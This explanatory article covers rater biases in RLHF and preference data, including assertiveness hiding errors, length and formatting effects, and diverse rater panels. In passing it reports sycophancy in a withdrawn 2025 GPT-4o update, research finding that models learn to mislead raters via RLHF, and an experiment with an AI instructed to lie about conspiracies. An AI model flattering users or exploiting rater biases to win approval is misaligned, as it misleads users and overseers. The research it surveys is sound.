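# Rater biases shared across human populations, and whether diverse panels of raters can correct them

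## How do human ratings shape AI systems, and what makes a rater bias "shared"?

In AI development, a rater is a person who scores an AI system's answers or picks the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to rank competing models. Some of the raters' mistakes follow a pattern. Studies find that people tend to favour answers that are longer, more confident or more fluent, and that they often miss factual errors in them. A model trained on ratings can learn this pattern along with the raters' sound judgments. One proposed remedy is a more diverse panel, with raters from more countries, languages, cultures and political camps, whose errors might cancel out. Whether this can work depends on whether people in those groups make different mistakes or the same ones.

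### From a rating to a model

The best-known way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. A model that can already produce text writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. Often the rater uses a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice of A or B before training. Ordinary users supply similar data when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they like.

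The record of all these choices is called preference data. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is only better than the other answer shown, and both may be wrong.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on the preference data. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model outputs a single number that predicts how highly a rater would score the answer. Finally, the developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because having a person judge every answer during training would cost far too much.

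Developers use preferences from both humans and other AI models, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. People still do some of this rating. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. In mathematics and some other fields, a program can check whether an answer is right, so human preferences matter most where no such check exists.

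### How choices become scores

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

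Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

To fit a reward model, the developer runs this formula backwards, starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that would make them likely. This is done by adjusting the reward model to reduce a penalty of $-\ln P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over all the pairs. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If two answers are equally accurate and 60 of 100 raters choose the longer one, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of the longer answer. If this happens across many pairs, the reward model will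 add something to an answer's score for length, whatever the raters' reasons were, because the data don't record them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue more generally that single overall scores hide the trade-offs a rater made, and that raters who look for shortcuts will rely on properties that are easy to see, such as fluency, over those that take work to check.

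*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but they train on the score, which inherits the weaknesses of the raters' approval.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, and the last step of training makes that score the target.

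A well-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model validate nearly anything a user told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

### Taste, noise and bias

In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 raters chose answer A, the result could have three explanations. The raters may want different things, with 73 preferring the kind of answer that A is and 27 preferring something else. All 100 may find the two answers close, so that each would pick A about 73 times in 100 tries. Or nearly all of them might pick B if they checked the facts, but A won because it sounds better. The preference data look the same in all three cases, and the formula returns the same gap of 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)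 credits Qin and colleagues with mathematically proving part of this problem, that no finite set of two-way choices is enough to recover the mix of preferences when raters want different things. Developers would need rankings of three or more answers.

It helps to write a rating as a sum,

$$s = v + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the score the rater would endorse after checking the answer with enough time and information. Differences in $v$ between people are differences in taste, because people want different things. Noise, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the score that changes when the same person rates the same answer again. Bias, $b$, is a steady departure from $v$ that remains when the rating is repeated and that the rater would correct after checking.

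People's tastes differ more about some qualities of an AI answer than about others. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains ratings of 21 language models by crowdworkers recruited for geographic and demographic diversity. Before rating anything, each participant scored the importance of several attributes of AI answers from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 of these participants. Factuality averaged 89 with a standard deviation of 16, so most people scored it near the top of the scale. The item on values averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. Hardly anyone wants false statements, but a panel can disagree about values without anybody being mistaken.

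Human ratings are noisier than one might guess. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 59%. The sample is small, but larger datasets show similar inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater scored the same stock reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

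Developers can mostly overcome purely random noise by paying for more ratings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial preference data in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling law under study kept its mathematical form but fit the data slightly less closely. Inconsistency among real raters, however, can bias ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering would produce better reward models. But if a developer assumes that all inconsistency is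 noise that will average out, the averaged ratings will sometimes be biased towards permissiveness.

The same paper raises a harder problem for the sum above, that $v$ may not exist. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also read the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in taste but comes from unclear instructions. These problems are most serious for contested questions of value. They are much less serious when raters judge whether a stated fact is true, where what a rater would endorse after checking is well defined.

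### When is a preference for length or confidence a bias?

Length and assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer states its content, are surface features. A writer can change either one without making the answer more or less correct. A preference for either one is not necessarily a bias.

A longer answer may well contain more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares preference judgments with grading by rubric, and in its data the text that the researchers had constructed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A rater who always picked the longer text would have been right more often than the human raters, who picked the better text 66.9% of the time. It can also be reasonable to want confidence. Someone who has to act on an answer may prefer a plain statement to a page of qualifications, and a writer who knows the subject often sounds surer than one who does not.

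Questions that have a right answer give the cleanest evidence of whether a rating reflects bias or taste. If a rater has to say whether a claim is true and accepts a false one because of its tone, taste cannot explain the mistake. Researchers use the term "false positive" for a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers caught fewer factual errors in assertive answers, which is evidence of bias, whereas a liking for assertive answers could simply be taste. A developer can also compare hurried judgments with unhurried ones, because a rater who would reject an answer after a longer look does not really prefer it. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and took the correct answer from a group of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

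Experiments that change only a surface feature, such as length, can show that it affects ratings, but not that raters would regret being influenced by it. They are also hard to do well. *JudgmentBench* reversed which text in each pair was longer and asked returning raters to judge again, but it acknowledges that the rewriting may have changed quality as well as length.

What people say they want is another kind of evidence. If a preference for length is partly taste, people who ask for short answers should reward length less. Chen and colleagues tested this using the written comments that PRISM participants left after their conversations. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation, and for more in the ratings of people who had asked for longer answers. The preference is therefore at least partly a taste that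 people are aware of.

The same study leaves plenty of room for bias. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the opening survey had not mentioned, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as the text measures designed to match the surveyed attributes. Participants' priorities among those attributes did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Chen and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that people lack insight into what sways them and that simple text measures are a poor stand-in for qualities such as informativeness as a reader perceives it. Because the study compared ratings with the features and perceived qualities of answers, and not with an answer key, its results cannot show how much of the weight on length raters would defend rather than withdraw.

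### Shared biases and diverse panels

A bias produced by a surface feature is shared when its average effect on ratings has the same sign in every group under consideration, even if its size varies. Suppose that a confident tone adds 8 points to ratings in one country, 5 in another and 1 in a third, beyond what the raters would endorse after checking. This bias is shared, but it would not be if raters in one of the countries took 2 points off for the same tone.

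The definition concerns averages, so a few people in each group may lean the other way. It also depends on which groups are compared, so a bias that American and British raters share may no longer count as shared once researchers add raters from Japan. A preference that everybody has is not necessarily a shared bias, since people everywhere may prefer clear answers and still prefer them no matter how much checking they do.

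Diverse panels are meant to reduce bias by using raters who make different errors. Technical vocabulary may impress one rater and put off another, and raters in one country may trust a blunt answer that raters elsewhere find suspect. Combining their ratings should partly offset these errors and bring the result closer to what they would all endorse. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, combining judgments recovers the signal when raters understand the question in the same way and hold stable views, and the rating task does not systematically distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error. Even apart from errors, diversity matters because raters from a single country cannot represent what people in other countries want.

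The concern is that the conditions may fail in the same direction for everyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example from hiring, where people who compare candidates in pairs may tend to judge men the better fit. If all of them lean that way, asking more of them only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Ratings of AI answers carry the same risk. If raters in every group give a confident tone more credit than it deserves, then every $\bar{b}_g$ is positive, so no weighted average of them is zero.

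## Do raters miss factual errors when an answer sounds sure?

The main evidence that a confident tone hides errors comes from Hosking and colleagues, who carefully checked AI answers for errors and compared what they found with the errors crowdworkers marked. Later researchers planted errors, asked readers how credible an answer seemed, or watched whether people followed wrong advice. Their results mostly support the same conclusion, with some exceptions for hedged and polite answers.

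### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues began with ten kinds of error that an answer to almost any request should avoid. An answer could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or badly formatted. It could claim abilities that a chatbot lacks, refuse a reasonable request or contradict itself. It could also contain factual errors or be inconsistent with information in the request, as when a summary changes a figure from the article.

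The requests were for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four models of the time answered them, and the researchers added human-written texts for comparison. They hired native English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. One group marked whether each answer contained each kind of error, and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. In total, the raters made 4,440 annotations of 900 answers, including quality checks.

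The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score, using a linear model:

$$\text{predicted score} = s_0 - \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if raters marked an error of type $k$ and 0 if they did not, and $w_k$ is the number of points the score falls when they marked one. The fitting method, Lasso regression, penalises large weights and sets a weight to zero if that error type adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

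The types that dropped out occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, too few to affect the fit, so their zeros don't show that raters are indifferent to harmful answers. The low weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, because raters may have noticed the errors and cared little, or not noticed them. Crowdworkers also made the error marks used in the regression, and if they missed most of the errors, the estimate understates how much a recognised error lowers a rating. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about anything else, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

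Some of the answers were decoys that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the decoy below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in the decoys, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. An answer on the wrong topic is no more likely to be false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions. If so, tone could affect how a rater judges facts without the rater thinking about tone.

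For almost every error type, raters who completed an error checklist before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked the errors more closely than those of raters who saw no checklist. The researchers call this priming. A developer who only asks which answer is better should therefore expect the preference data to give errors less weight than if the same raters had first completed a checklist.

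### The same requests in a different tone

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions before the requests. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the subject very well. Another asked for a cautious, defensive and uncertain answer, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no added instruction. The raters saw the answers but not the instructions. The 1,500 answers came from the same four models as before and Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

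Telling a model to sound sure might also make it wrong more often, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their own counts as the reference. They left out refusals because the hesitant instruction had raised them from 3.5% to 24%. Including them did not significantly change the conclusions. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by raters | Found by the researchers | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
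|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Raters marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in hesitant answers, but about one-eleventh as many in assertive ones. They also reversed the researchers' order in the first three rows, marking errors most often in the hesitant answers, where the researchers had found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues noticed that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

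In this experiment, complex language did not hide factual errors the way assertive language did. Raters marked about the same share of errors in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Technical vocabulary may still impress people in other ways.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the only reason raters missed errors, because they also missed inconsistencies, which they needed only the request to find. Raters flagged inconsistency 58% as often as the researchers did in hesitant answers, 33% as often in ordinary ones and 13% as often in assertive ones. The instructions also told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have looked up much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several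 kinds of error.

The percentages in the last column are not exact detection rates, partly because the researchers combined several raters' marks by taking the most common one, which can erase an error that only one person noticed. Suppose four raters each catch 20% of errors independently, and a two-two tie counts as half a mark. The combined marks would then record only about 10% of the errors. If each rater caught 50%, the combined rate would also be 50%. The method therefore makes low detection rates look even lower, and probably exaggerates the difference between tones.

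The samples also differ, because the raters judged all the answers and the researchers checked only a subset. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five sets, each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers or fewer, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly the difference between 6 wrong answers and 14. Chance could account for much of that. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

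The two overall rates also can't show whether raters and researchers marked the same answers. Some of the errors raters marked in hesitant answers may be false alarms. A rater who checked nothing and took an unsure tone as a sign of error would also mark more errors in hesitant answers and fewer in assertive ones. That would still be a bias, but hedging would be making raters suspicious without making them more careful.

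Answers that raters found more assertive also got higher overall quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may come across as more assertive. The question's wording adds to the doubt. Under the heading "Persuasiveness", raters judged how assertive and persuasive each answer was, and a better answer will usually be more persuasive whatever its tone. Comparing answers by the hidden instructions used to produce them is less affected by this problem. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and hesitant answers scored lowest.

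The researchers also plotted scores against length. Raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. They marked more factual errors in short and long answers than in medium-length ones, although one might expect errors to increase as an answer makes more claims.

### Planted errors

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers, inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Three annotators then compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. The researchers had not manipulated the tone, so raters miss many errors even without extra assertiveness.

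*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied both the errors and the tone in an AI model's explanations. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw an image with a short description of a social situation, and the model's step-by-step explanation of why the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or described something that wasn't there. To vary the tone, the researchers changed only the markers of certainty, such as "might" and "perhaps" for hedged or "definitely" and "clear" for confident, and checked that this had not altered the length. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

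Raters reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. After adjusting for the type of error and the difficulty of each scenario, a confident tone lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. The effect is clear but much smaller than the contrast in Hosking and colleagues' table suggests. This study also gives stronger evidence that tone is the cause, because the researchers edited the wording of explanations whose flaws they already knew.

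The three percentages appear to include the explanations without errors, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that did not exist. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. The effect was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest planted errors to find. Participants noticed 39.4% of them, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details.

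Average agreement and trust hardly changed with tone, even though participants who missed a planted error trusted the system more than those who found it (3.12 versus 1.99 on a seven-point scale). The size of the tone effect can explain this. If a confident tone lowers error reports by 6.5 percentage points, and each missed error goes with 1.13 more points of trust, average trust should rise by only about 0.07 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. A developer who asked people only how much they trusted a model would therefore have missed the drop in error reports.

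The explanations in this experiment were moral judgments about images, where the right verdict is often debatable. The same percentages may not apply to facts such as dates or dosages.

### Fluent answers and credible ones

Fluency is a different surface feature from assertiveness, since a well-written answer can be full of doubt. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how users weigh fluency against accuracy when rating AI systems. Users rated an eloquent system that shared incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

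This does not show that the users overlooked the errors. The two systems differed in both fluency and accuracy, so equal ratings mean that fluency raised the ratings about as much as the errors lowered them. Some users may have noticed the errors and forgiven them.

A conversational manner may have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to the chatbot's personable manner, which they say weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and subjective judgment.

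People can also give better ratings to an AI system that is misleading them on purpose. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model argued for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against, and they reported more trust in AI. These ratings are not evidence about assertiveness, because the experiments compared two sides of an argument rather than two tones, but they do show that a reader can find a misleading answer informative. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading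 conversations.

### Wrong advice and the end of "I don't know"

A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is right should ideally say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

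In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know." In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded people of this rule at every question. In the fifth, they also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

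| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Fourth, with reminders | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Fourth, with reminders | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

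People with AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right. Some must therefore have accepted the model's wrong answer when they had, or could have reached, the right one. They also felt much surer. In the third experiment, average confidence without payment rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 when AI was available.

Payment helped only in part. It made people consult the model less often where they had a choice, and those with AI got more answers right. With reminders, it also made them somewhat more willing to answer "I don't know." Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments, and AI and payment acted largely independently. Yet paid participants with AI in the fourth experiment still answered about 76% of the questions wrong. At ten cents a question,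 that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without AI and nothing for anyone who wrote "I don't know" all six times.

These experiments measure whether people act on an answer, not how they rate it. They also had no condition in which the AI sounded unsure, so they cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of having an answer at all. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once an answer was available, or took fluency as a sign that they knew enough. The model was nearly always wrong by design, so the results don't show whether people would decline as rarely with a model that is usually right.

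Still, the fifth experiment resembles the rater's situation quite closely, since a rater always has the AI's answer on the screen. If merely seeing an answer makes people feel that they know it, raters will have little reason to look the fact up. An "unsure" button may not help much either, because they won't feel unsure. The payment results suggest that effort explains some of this, and that people can override a wrong answer when accepting it costs them money.

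### When doubt and politeness help

Hedging seems to reduce reliance on wrong answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. UC Irvine (2025) likewise reported that uncertainty phrasing can help users judge an answer's accuracy.

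The evidence conflicts on the separate question of whether people like or trust hedged answers less. Hosking and colleagues' raters gave hesitant answers the lowest scores, while Park and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction, and accuracy. In a word-guessing game, 156 participants trusted advice that expressed medium uncertainty more than advice that sounded very sure or very unsure.

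The findings may conflict partly because the doubt was more informative in some studies than in others. Hosking and colleagues made their models sound unfamiliar with every topic, whether or not the answer was right. That kind of doubt doesn't help readers judge an answer, so marking it down is fairly reasonable. A hedge that appears mainly on answers likely to be wrong is useful, and someone who has seen it work may come to trust the system more. This can't be the whole explanation, because medium uncertainty did best in the word game regardless of accuracy. A moderate hedge may also strike people as honest or modest, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

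An answer's tone can also make people less susceptible to its errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot and found them less susceptible to its false statements when it was polite. This seems to conflict with Liao and Sundar's result for conversational chatbots. But an answer can be polite without being chatty or confident, and researchers who treat all three as "friendliness" will probably get inconsistent results.

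General warnings about AI errors are less targeted than hedges on individual answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who had read a structured notice about the risks of AI health information reported average trust of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among 116 people who had not. Lower trust is an improvement only if people mainly lose trust in wrong answers, and an overall trust score cannot show whether they did. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) looked at this more directly by asking 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine, slightly false and grossly false answers. Even without a warning, people rated the genuine answers most accurate and the grossly false ones least accurate. A warning made them better at detecting the false answers and did not significantly lower their ratings of the genuine ones.

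## Do raters reward length and formatting for their own sake?

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but they also tend to contain more information. A rater who prefers an answer that covers three side effects of a drug to one that covers two may be rewarding the third side effect, not the extra words. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones but not safer. Four AI models acting as judges showed a similar pattern in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). They picked the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Neither result shows which answer would have won at equal length.

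Researchers try to separate the effect of length from that of content in three main ways. They can collect many votes on ordinary answers and use a regression to estimate how much length affects the votes when the competing models are equally strong. They can rewrite an answer to make the same points in more words and see which version raters prefer. Or they can take pairs in which the better answer is also longer, reverse which is longer, and ask the raters again. Each method relies on an assumption that is hard to check. The regression must include everything that matters, the rewriting must keep the content, and the reversal must change only length.

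### Statistical control on the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. In 2024 the organisers wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written when the site still belonged to the research group LMSYS, describes how they added style to the formula:

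$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ measures how much their answers differ in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The features are the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. To calculate $z_k$, the organisers divide the difference between the two answers' values for feature $k$ by the sum of those values, then normalise the result so that the weights are comparable. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

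The regression gave these weights:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists exists because answers with lists tend to be longer. If one unit of normalised length is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against one from an equally strong model.

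That advantage is modest in a single vote, but a model that writes at length has it in nearly every vote, and many models on the leaderboard have similar scores. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top model stayed the same. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emotional tone and emoji to the regression and still found a weight of 0.238 on length. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in that ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

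Because the formula includes a separate strength for each model, the weight on length depends on whether the same model does better in votes where its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, not simply on whether better models write more. But useful content can also make an answer longer. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question. The regression then attributes some of the explanation's benefit to length, and the corrected ranking underrates the model. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

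Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar leaderboard on which users compare answers in the middle of their own conversations. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the raw data showed that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth on the leaderboard.

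The same regression also gave a positive weight to loading time, as if users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thinking, but says that a factor missing from the regression could also explain the result. Since hardly anyone wants to wait for an answer, the weight on loading time is a good reason not to assume that the weight on length means users like length itself.

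As of October 28, 2026, Arena still used style control in its default text ranking, according to LLM Reference's leaderboard tracker, *Chatbot Arena*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that it switched its web search leaderboard back to the ordinary formula in August 2025, because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them first. In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts a user's ongoing chat, and found two more biases in them. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

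These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the same votes can still learn the preference for length.

### Rewriting an answer to make it longer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Raters compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so any traces that rewriting leaves in a text should be in both versions.

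The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Three crowdworkers in the United States or the United Kingdom judged each pair that tested length, structure or jargon, and the majority decided. The pairs that tested vagueness were about research on language technology, so three of the researchers judged those themselves.

People preferred the lengthened version, whose extra words added little, in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in only 20.9%. The raw association between length and preference would suggest the opposite.

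By contrast, reward models chose the version with more structure, such as numbered points, in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Raters therefore seem to reward formatting even when the content stays nearly the same. That could well be taste, since a list is often easier to use than a paragraph. It would be a bias if the layout led people to overlook errors, but this experiment did not test that.

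The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same public preference dataset. They favored most of the other features considerably more than people did, choosing the lengthened version in 60.1% of pairs, the version with more jargon in 47.5% and the vaguer version in about 61%. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across five features, including agreement with the user's opinions, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

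Reward models favor jargon more than humans do, even though they are trained largely on human choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality because the two go together in the training data. Technical terms often come with real expertise in ordinary answers, but a reward model that has learned this association will apply it even when the terms are the only difference between two answers and a person can see that they add nothing.

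These results don't establish that raters are immune to padding. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, about 90 pairs remained for each feature, so the 33.7% for length has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, which still leaves it below half. A bigger problem is that the raters saw two versions of one answer side by side, which makes padding easy to spot, and had to justify their choices in writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. In most preference data, the two answers make different points in a different order, so a rater would have to read both closely to tell whether the longer one contains more information.

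The rewriting also changed some of the content. In one example, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise. The long version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. Some raters may have chosen longer versions because of additions like these.

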